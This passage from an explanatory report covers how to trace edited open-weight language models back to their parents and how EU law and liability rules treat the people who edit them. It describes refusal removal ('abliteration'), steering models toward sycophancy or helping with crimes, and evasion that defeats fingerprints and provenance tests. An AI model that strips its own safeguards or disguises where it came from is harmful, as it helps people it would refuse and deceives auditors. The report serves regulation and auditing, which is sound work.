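A better record would give the hash of each parent model and describe what the editor did, though it would still depend on the editor's honesty. The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues offers a vocabulary for the description, with separate entries for what changed, why, with what data, for how long and in how much of the model. An operator could also use it to record run-time steering.

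### Recovering a recipe from the weights

Someone who has the weights can check a claim about ancestry, and sometimes recover the recipe. In the first interpolation example, A = (2, 0), B = (4, 2) and a = 0.25 gave W = (2.5, 0.5). Suppose an investigator has all three files but doesn't know a. The edit moved the weights by W − A = (0.5, 0.5), and the full step from A to B is B − A = (2, 2). Projecting the first onto the second measures how far along the line from A to B the edit went:

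a = (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 2²) = 2/8 = 0.25

W lies exactly a quarter of the way from A to B. With two weights this could be a coincidence, but a model with billions of weights would not fall on the line between two others by chance.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that does the same calculation for real merges. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions in each file. A sample is enough because merging mixes the sampled weights in roughly the same proportions as the rest. They tested it on Monarch-7B, whose creator had merged three models with DARE and published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool's estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

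Even so, the tool did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Two of the three donors had nearly parallel task vectors, and DARE's random deletions had added a lot of noise. Bin Adil and Aamir set a strict threshold because an ordinary fine-tuned model can look slightly like a merge of its relatives, and they consider a false accusation worse than a missed case.

The calculation also works only if the investigator has the right candidate models. If B is private, the investigator can see that W differs from A by (0.5, 0.5), but can't tell whether B = (4, 2) with a = 0.25 or B = (3, 1) with a = 0.5. Fine-tuning A without any merging could also have produced W.

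A hidden donor can distort the shares of the known ones. Suppose the editor also adds a quarter of the French task vector, (−1, 3), to W, which gives (2.25, 1.25). An investigator who has only A and B would calculate

a = (0.25 × 2 + 1.25 × 2) / 8 = 0.375

instead of 0.25, because part of the French change points the same way as B − A. There would be a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5), which is a hint that something is missing, although further fine-tuning would leave a remainder too. In real models, task vectors from separate training runs are usually almost at right angles, so a hidden donor distorts the other shares less than it does here.

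Closely related donors are a bigger problem. Suppose a third candidate, D, is (3, 1), halfway between A and B. Then W could contain a quarter of B or half of D, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which. Bin Adil and Aamir found a version of this problem with AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. When they included Monarch-7B and two decoys as candidates, the tool assigned the whole share to Monarch-7B. When they replaced these with older ancestors, it assigned 44% to one grandparent, although it didn't classify the model as a merge.

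The tool can also look for a single parent. In a test on real models, it picked the right parent for all 13 suspects and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, though with that many pairs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, because the new model never contains the old one's weights.

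### A test for independent training

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a formal test. The null hypothesis, rejected only on strong evidence, is that the two models started training from separate sets of random weights.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of the nodes in a layer. It pairs each node in one model with the most similar node in the other. If the models share an ancestor, node 1 usually pairs with node 1, node 2 with node 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order. Layers have thousands of nodes, so pairs that mostly match in order are extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. The test converts the degree of order into a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least that much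 order if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The 69 related pairs all had extremely small p-values. Among unrelated pairs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tester who called every pair below 0.05 related would misclassify about 5% of the unrelated pairs. A far stricter threshold, such as one in a billion, avoids this and still identifies all 69 related pairs.

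The test still identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens. It also found no false link between two models that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the same data from different random starts. Developers often train on much of the same public text, so a test that reacted to shared data would wrongly flag many of their models as derived from one another.

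Reordering a model's nodes can defeat this version of the test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version, which compares two sets of weights that an editor would have to reorder together. The second version also works on models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the same 210 pairs its results behaved like p-values and separated related from unrelated models.

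Neither version can distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling, so an abliterated copy of a Qwen model should register as related to the original and to every other model fine-tuned from the same base. To find the immediate parent, an investigator could subtract each candidate's weights from the copy's, look for the smallest or simplest difference, and check which model was released first.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

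*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for a model that the investigator can only query. The investigator sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a control model. The investigator declares a match only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control.

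Suppose the suspect's first token matches the possible parent's on 60% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control's on 55%. If the true match rates were equal (the null hypothesis), a gap this large would arise only about once in 20,000 tries, so the tester rejects that hypothesis. A gap of one percentage point would arise by chance about a fifth of the time, so the tester would not reject it.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They set the threshold so that chance would produce a false match at most 5% of the time, after adjusting for the number of controls. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct.

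Adding prompts found more derivatives but also made a larger share of the matches wrong. With enough prompts, the test detects small but real similarities unrelated to ancestry, such as those between two models trained on similar text. The 5% threshold protects only against bad luck in the choice of prompts. The choice of controls also affects accuracy. When Nikolić and colleagues used four random controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the declared matches were correct.

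Zhu and colleagues found a case where comparing outputs would mislead someone tracing a model's source. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs were less similar to Llama 2's than those of the original Llama 7B, which Meta had trained separately.

These error rates may be good enough for deciding which models to audit first, but basing an accusation on them is risky, especially in a large search. Suppose a test finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If an auditor screens 10,000 models and 100 of them are derivatives, the test will flag 85 models correctly and 99 wrongly. A match is much more likely to be correct when the investigator already suspects a particular parent. Nikolić and colleagues found that nearly all declared matches were correct in that situation.

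Kuditipudi and colleagues showed how to compute exact p-values from a suspect model's answers, provided that the developer has kept a record of its training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model predicts examples from late in training slightly better than those from early on. If a suspect model predicts a developer's later examples better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from that developer's model. The null hypothesis is that the suspect has no connection with that training run, in which case the order of the examples should not affect its predictions. Training two models on the same text in different orders would not cause a false positive.

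The test covered more than 40 derivatives of two families of open models, including some made by averaging weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The method also showed that one widely used research model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its dataset than its developer had documented.

The main obstacle is access to the training order. Few developers of open-weight models publish their training data, and many would be reluctant to show it to a court or a rival. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can check the result.

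Tests based on answers examine the service that a customer uses, so they should often identify the underlying model even if the operator steers it, but they wouldn't reveal the steering. *Stemma* (2026), another such test, counts two services as related if they run the same model in different configurations. It assumes that the operator isn't trying to detect the test questions or disguise the answers, although an operator who has lied about a model's origin has an obvious reason to do both. Nikolić and colleagues make a similar assumption.

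### Whether fingerprints survive merging

A fingerprint is a measurable feature that a model's descendants tend to keep and unrelated models lack. Several papers in 2026 reported fingerprints that survive merging. Three of them, *FNF*, *AttnDiff* and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested EvoLLM-JP-7B, which merges a Japanese model with two mathematics models. All three found clear similarity between it and each of its donors. *AttnDiff* also reported that comparing the weights directly gave similarity scores of about 0.999 for every donor, while one method that uses only the models' answers gave 0.28 to 0.40.

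These results are less impressive than they look because all three donors descend from Mistral-7B and were already very similar. A score of 0.999 shows that the merged model belongs to the Mistral family, but another Mistral descendant that had no part in the merge might score about as high. To identify the donors, a fingerprint would have to give lower scores to relatives that weren't part of the merge. Bin Adil and Aamir's calculation comes closer to this because it uses only the differences between related models.

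*AttnDiff* also covers FuseLLM-7B, whose developers started from Llama 2's weights and combined its behaviour with that of two other models without averaging weights. Comparing weights gave a similarity of 0.9997 for Llama 2 and almost zero for the other two. The *AttnDiff* fingerprint gave those two about 0.79, so some trace of them may survive in how FuseLLM-7B processes text.

Refusal can serve as a fingerprint too. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the directions in their activations that control refusal. The method works after ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but the paper reports that it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. Abliteration suppresses the directions that the method measures, so the method is probably poor at tracing copies whose refusals have been removed this way.

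A developer can also plant its own mark before release, for example by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. This can't help with models that are already public. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research in which deliberate evasion defeated fingerprints that had seemed robust, and they don't claim that their own tool would withstand a determined opponent.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

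On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, someone using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. According to TMTPost (2025), the accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

The accuser's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. This gives a curve from the first layer to the last, and the curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models in the paper typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and derived models above 0.9. The accuser also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

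Huawei's research laboratory denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, The Star, 2025). It also said that it had followed the relevant standards when using other people's open-source code (*Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Yicai).

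The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak proof. The curve reduces the many weights in each layer to a few numbers, and two teams with similar designs and training methods might get similar curves. The accuser also chose the measure and the models to compare, and the correlation of 0.927 has no exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues had much stronger evidence about Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. Their test matched its individual nodes to those of Llama 2 70B with a p-value too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number, while the p-values for two unrelated models of the same size were 0.54 and 0.57.

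The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is consistent with Huawei's statement. It doesn't show that Huawei reused Alibaba's weights, because a company can run its own weights with someone else's software, and open-source licences often require it to keep such notices.

Proof that Pangu's weights came from Qwen would have contradicted Huawei's account of how it trained the model, but it would not have shown that Huawei broke the law. Many licences allow people to build on a model if they keep the original notices, so a court would still have needed to know which licence applied and what Huawei did to comply with it.

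According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the accuser's analysis was later taken offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. They think public tools would help with the next dispute, because both sides could repeat the same calculation and see how unrelated models score. Their own tool reports at most that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

### Finding the person who made the edit

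All these methods connect one model to another, but none identifies the editor. Two people who run the same software on the same original can produce nearly identical files, and the person who uploads a file may have got it from someone else. Comparing weights could still give investigators a lead. If several accounts publish copies with exactly the same unusual changes, the files probably have a common source.

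To trace a model file to a person, investigators need records from outside the model, such as account details, payments and server logs. Hosts and inference providers hold these records, but a Hugging Face account may lead only to a disposable email address. If the original model was gated, the list of people who downloaded it could have thousands of names.

A cryptographic signature can link an edit to whoever holds the signing key. A company that adapts models for hospitals has good reason to sign them, because customers can then check that nobody has altered them since. Someone who prepares a model for criminals would leave it unsigned. Unless the law requires editors to register their changes, signed records will mostly cover editors who are willing to be identified.

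Investigators may have only some text, such as a threatening message, and want to know which model wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two ways to link text to a model. One needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than such a message contains. The other can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order. Even a successful match would identify only the model, which thousands of people may be using.

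## When EU law treats the editor of a model as its provider

The EU's AI Act assigns most of its duties for general-purpose models to the provider, the party that develops a model (or has it developed) and puts it on the European market under its own name. The developer of an open-weight model is its provider, but the Act is much less clear about someone who edits that model and publishes the result. An editor who counts as a new provider has duties for the edited copy, while one who doesn't has none under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however differently the copy behaves.

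The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the Act on this point (European Commission, 2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says in its answers to common questions that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What a provider has to do

A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported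 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute.

The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft.

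Providers who publish a model's weights under a genuinely free licence don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Someone who uploads a model to a public repository is its provider, and the host is not. But the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This may exclude a hobbyist who shares an edited model for fun. Many of the accounts that publish models with their refusals removed seem to belong to individuals.

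### The one-third threshold

Under the guidelines, an editor becomes a provider only if the edit significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change. For many language models, it estimates training computation as six operations per parameter for each training token.

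A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Interpolating two models of this size takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one ten-trillionth of the threshold. Finding a steering or refusal direction from 20,000 tokens of text takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one 750-millionth of the threshold.

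Ordinary fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. It doesn't change the number of parameters, so an editor who trains all the weights crosses the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is five trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, and they would have needed about 600 times as many to reach the threshold.

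It is doubtful whether cheap edits involve any training computation. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Interpolation produces new parameters, so its few operations arguably count, although nobody trains anything. Run-time steering leaves the parameters unchanged, so it would count as zero. The question makes no practical difference while the threshold is so high.

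An editor who doesn't know how much computation the original took, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. These are the thresholds that would apply if the original had only just qualified for its class, so they are usually lower, and therefore stricter, than the true one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold is about 1/63 of the true one. The draft guidelines would have set it lower still, at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That lower figure is still 14 billion times the computation that interpolation takes.

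### Whether removing refusals changes systemic risk

The threshold is only an indication, so in principle an edit that uses less computation could still make someone a provider if it changes the model enough. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) read the guidelines this way in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance professionals. The Commission sounds stricter in its answers to common questions, where it says that editors become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's computation.

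Refusal removal is the hardest case. It adds no knowledge, so the model's generality and capabilities stay roughly the same, and any argument for treating the editor as the provider has to rest on systemic risk. An edited copy of a very capable model is more dangerous in the ordinary sense because it helps people the original would have refused. The original's provider may also have relied on those refusals to meet its duty to reduce risk, and the edit removes them.

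Two passages in the guidelines support the opposite reading. A developer can't get a model out of the systemic-risk class by arguing that it has good safeguards, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks. If the risk exists regardless of the safeguards, removing them arguably doesn't change it. The Commission also justifies the editor's duties on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. But with thousands of edited copies online, any developer can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals. The text supports either reading, though an editor who relied on the one-third figure would have a good defence.

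### Merges and repeated edits

The rule is hard to apply to merging, because merging takes little compute even when the models being merged took a lot of compute to train. Suppose an editor merges two models that other people fine-tuned from the 70-billion-parameter original, on 10 billion tokens each. Each fine-tuning run took 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The guidelines refer to the computation "used for the modification", which most naturally means the editor's own. Counted that way, the merge uses trillions of times less computation than the threshold. Adding the donors' fine-tuning brings the total to 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.13% of the computation used to train the original. If the donors' pretraining counts too, the total is about twice that used to train the original, and almost anyone who merges two large models becomes a provider.

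The guidelines are more explicit about a merged model's total training compute, which is a separate question and helps determine whether the model is in the systemic-risk class. The total includes the computation that went into all the combined weights. Counting the two donors' shared pretraining twice gives about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold, while counting it once gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Counting it once makes more sense, since a merge of two closely related models is seldom much more capable than either, but the guidelines don't specify this method.

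The Commission's guidelines also have no rule for the combined effect of successive edits. If ten editors in a row each used 5% of the original model's training computation, they would together add 50% to it, but none of them would cross the threshold for becoming a provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a rule in the Commission's consultation document that would have covered some of these cases by making an editor a provider if the edit took the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They thought this rightly stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines leave the rule out of their section on editors.

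Adding up computation would make no difference anyway for edits that need so little of it, since an editor would have to interpolate the model ten trillion times for the total to matter. But the effects of these edits can accumulate, as when two merges each use up part of a model's safety margin. For high-risk systems, which come under separate rules, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial change. CERRE warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

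The original developer can make the same edits without becoming a new provider, because the threshold applies only to other parties, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anything the developer does to its own model after pretraining is part of that model's lifecycle, and the developer's existing duties continue. Alibaba could therefore merge two versions of Qwen and remain responsible for the result, while an unrelated party that published an identical merge would probably have no duties under these rules.

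### Why the Commission chose a high threshold

The Commission argues that a modification on this scale probably changes the model enough that regulators and the companies building on it need new documentation. Such a modification also probably used a lot of new data, which makes the copyright policy and the data summary useful. The threshold is relative because training on a given text takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times the size, so a fixed number would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. The Commission accepts that few editors cross the threshold now, but it expects more to do so as they use more computation and says it may change its approach.

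A high threshold also means that most businesses that adapt a model, such as a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, don't have to work out whether the law treats them as its provider.

These are good reasons for a rule about fine-tuning, and the guidelines say that modifications typically involve training on additional data. But cheap edits use little or no data, and their effect is almost unrelated to the computation they take. Perin and colleagues, for example, made a model far more sycophantic without training it. Afdideh and colleagues also warn that the threshold may miss steering and direct edits to a model's knowledge.

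Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because removing refusals takes less computation than almost any useful fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the hospital and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model. To distinguish dangerous low-compute edits from harmless ones, the law would need a criterion other than computation.

### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test, a consequence scan, in which the editor works out who the change could affect and what might go wrong. They base the scan on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how easy to notice they are. An editor who exceeded the threshold, or who found a major new risk in the scan, would become a provider unless there was extensive evidence to the contrary.

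One simpler rule would presume that every fine-tuning is substantial until tests show otherwise. This would account for the finding that even a little fine-tuning can unexpectedly make a model misbehave, but small companies may not be able to do the testing. Another would judge whether a change is substantial only by the amount of computation used. That would be easy to apply, but it would miss changes that use little computation and have large effects.

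The result of the scan depends on the purpose of the change. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass, while connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files might not, even though the computation is the same. Hacker and Holweg typically treat removing safeguards by altering a model's parameters as a substantial change, however little computation it takes. In their view, the editor would take on the ordinary duties if the change significantly increased any risk relevant to the Act, but would take on the systemic-risk duties only if it affected systemic risk.

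Under this test, merging a mathematics skill into a chat model would probably not make someone a provider, but merging in a model that doesn't refuse requests probably would. Hacker and Holweg don't classify run-time steering. The closest case they discuss is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They treat it as an insubstantial change unless it creates a major risk, for example by telling the model to produce hate speech. By the same reasoning, steering a model to be less flattering would be insubstantial, but steering it to be more willing to help with crimes would not.

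The test assesses something more relevant than the threshold does, but its result is harder to predict. Two honest editors could disagree about whether a risk is major. For example, an abliterated model with one billion parameters may refuse nothing but still be unable to help anyone do much harm. Editors also scan their own models, and a person who sells models to criminals is unlikely to report a major risk. A regulator could redo the scan later, but only after finding the model and the editor.

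Hacker and Holweg also want the EU to set up a voluntary repository where developers deposit the original versions of their models, and a voluntary register where editors record the main features of their changes. The database that the Act already requires covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions rather than models. An investigator could use a deposited original to check whether it has the same fault as the edited version. The deposited models would also help tools like Bin Adil and Aamir's, which can identify the parents of a merged model only if they are among the candidates it compares. But like signatures, a voluntary register would mostly cover editors who are willing to be identified.

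### Measuring how much behaviour changed

A regulator could also measure how much an edit changes a model's behaviour, regardless of how someone made the edit. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

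Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Testers score the original and the edited model in four broad cognitive domains, and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose the original scores 5, 4, 3 and 4, and the edited copy scores 5, 4, 4 and 3. The distance between them is

|5 − 5| + |4 − 4| + |3 − 4| + |4 − 3| = 2

If the distance exceeds a limit, the copy counts as a new model. This measure suits repeated edits. If a second edit raises the third score by another point, the distance from the original becomes 3, the sum of the two steps. If a later edit reverses an earlier one, the distance is less than the sum of the steps, which is appropriate because the model has moved back towards the original.

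The other measure compares the answers that two models give to the same multiple-choice questions, and corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both would pick the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so they would be expected to agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.75. Identical models that are certain of their answers score 1, and independent models score 0. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

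Two models can have the same capability profile and still answer many individual questions differently. Comparing answers therefore detects narrower changes than comparing profiles, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their broad range of abilities.

That choice makes their main measure poor at detecting refusal removal. An abliterated copy can score almost the same as the original on general ability but respond very differently to a request for help with an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work. A regulator who wanted to catch refusal removal would need that addition, with harmful requests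 among the tests.

Merges would often look like minor changes too, since Hitit and colleagues found that merging adds little general ability, though a merge that damages a model could score as a large change. Run-time steering falls outside the framework because Pacchiardi and colleagues class it as a technique that doesn't directly modify the model. If an editor writes the same steering vector into the weights, the model has changed and the framework should apply. A legal rule based on this distinction would treat a service that steers at run time differently from one that edits the weights, even if customers couldn't tell them apart.

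| Edit | One-third threshold | Compute and consequence test (Hacker and Holweg) | Capability-profile distance (Pacchiardi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of two fine-tuned models | Not a provider, unless the donors' pretraining counts | Depends on the donors and on what the merged model is for | Usually a small change |
| Steering vector added at run time | Not a provider | Probably a provider only if the steering creates a major risk | Outside the framework |
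| Refusal-removed copy | Not a provider on computation, arguable on systemic risk | Usually a provider | Probably a small change |

Pacchiardi and colleagues call the testing "moderately burdensome" but don't estimate its cost. They point out that the profile could reuse tests that show whether a model is general-purpose. But the Commission mostly decides this from training computation, so an editor might not have those test results to reuse. An interpolation takes a few seconds of arithmetic, so even a modest set of tests would make up most of the editor's costs.

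To reduce testing, a regulator could look for simpler measures that predict how much an edit changes behaviour, such as the money, computation or data it took, or its strength. Checking such a measure would mean applying one kind of edit to several models at different strengths and seeing whether the measure predicts how much their profiles change. Cheap edits take almost no money, computation or data, so strength is the only one of these measures likely to be useful for them. For interpolation, the obvious measure of strength is *a*, the number that sets the mixture. Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that *a* could predict behaviour fairly well within a limited range, at least for closely matched models.

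Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for either measure, because they consider the choice a policy decision. They also doubt that a developer could predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model. That makes it hard for a developer to approve a range of later edits before release.

### High-risk systems under Article 25

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning a model plus the interface and other components that people use. It classes systems as high-risk if they serve certain purposes, including some in recruitment, education and law enforcement. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, by substantially modifying it, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

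None of these depends on how much computation is used. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original safety assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

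Cheap edits to a system that is already high-risk could easily qualify. CERRE lists changes to the model, its safeguards and its data sources among those that might affect compliance. Fafuła found that two models became more optimistic about share prices after edits that removed their refusals. A similar side effect in a recruitment tool could change which applicants are shortlisted, and the company that swapped in the edited model would need to have the system reassessed. It wouldn't have to repeat tests on parts the edit didn't affect.

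CERRE, whose analysis had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, finds many borderline cases. A retailer might use a vendor-provided setting to lower the score an applicant needs, and so change the tool's risks without touching its code. Staff might start using a general AI assistant to compare candidates, although nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment. In a hospital, an update to a system that estimates surgical risk could make a second system less reliable, because the second uses the first's scores to decide when to raise an alarm. The second system's provider might not know about the update. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't seem to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

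The original provider must help the new one with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer of open-weight models could put such a statement in its terms, though CERRE thinks the form of the statement needs clarifying.

Hacker and Holweg would extend the rule about names to general-purpose models. On their reading, a company that presents someone else's model as its own takes on the provider's duties, because it is asking customers to trust its brand. That could affect people who publish edited models under their own names. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that read the law differently. It sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name, but concluded that it was not the model's provider because it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult.

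Article 25 mostly applies to businesses that use AI for important decisions. It does little about the edited models that worry Hadley, because a chatbot that helps plan an attack isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Hacker and Holweg make the same point about a model fine-tuned to produce hate speech.

### What an editor would owe

When an editor becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines limit the editor's duties to the modification. The editor documents what changed, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only the new data. Someone who interpolates two models has no new data, and under a free licence doesn't need the documentation either, so treating every such editor as a provider would achieve almost nothing.

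The systemic-risk duties are much heavier. An editor who became the provider of a modified model with systemic risk would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. When the guidelines apply these duties, they do not repeat that an editor's obligations cover only the modification. A large company could meet these duties, but an individual who had merged two models at home could not, and would probably take the file down or publish it anonymously.

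An editor may also have duties before the original developer does. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. Clifford Chance, in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), interprets the rules as applying immediately to anyone else who significantly changes one of those models after that date, though the editor's duties cover only the change. Endal and colleagues consider the point unclear.

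They suggest two ways for businesses to deal with the uncertainty. A cautious company can document every adaptation as though it were a provider. A company that wants less paperwork can document only edits that clearly change the model's behaviour or risk, or that exceed the threshold, but it needs a stronger justification if a regulator disagrees. The cautious approach takes little work for a cheap edit, because a page naming the parent models, the method and the test results would cover most of the documentation. A mistake could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

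### The 2026 changes to the Act

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July, delayed the high-risk rules. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products. Article 25 will therefore have little practical effect on editors before December 2027. In June, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

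The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. It can therefore apply to an app that runs an edited image model, however little computation the edit took.

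## Who is liable when an edited model causes harm

Someone harmed by an edited model has to bring a civil claim to get compensation, and decide whom to sue, because fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a chat model that refuses to advise on mixing prescription medicines. A stranger removes the refusals and uploads the edited copy for free. A company runs the copy in a paid health app, and a customer who follows its advice takes two medicines that interact badly and ends up in hospital. Another customer has the app write a destructive program, then uses the program to wipe a neighbour's family photographs.

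The neighbour has an easy case against the customer who wiped the photographs, but it only helps him if he can find the customer and the customer has money. Otherwise, like the patient, he has to claim against the app company, the editor or the developer.

### No-fault liability for software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the directive's preamble lists AI systems as an example. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or the public is entitled to expect.

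Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. The patient's injury and the neighbour's photographs both qualify, although a neighbour with a free backup would have no material loss. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. Someone defamed by an edited model would have to rely on national tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it knew its search suggestions were defamatory. They expect courts to apply the same principle to people who develop or customise language models.

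The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares an edited model will probably escape liability. The exemption is less certain for a developer that gives its weights away but sells access to the same model, because the directive also covers free products supplied in the course of business. Some open-weight licences may not qualify as open source, since they restrict what people can do with the model.

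The exemption also doesn't protect a company that builds free software into a commercial product. An injured person can hold that company liable for defects in the free component, even when the component's author is exempt. The app company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that a stranger made the edit.

### Whether a free edit can be substantial

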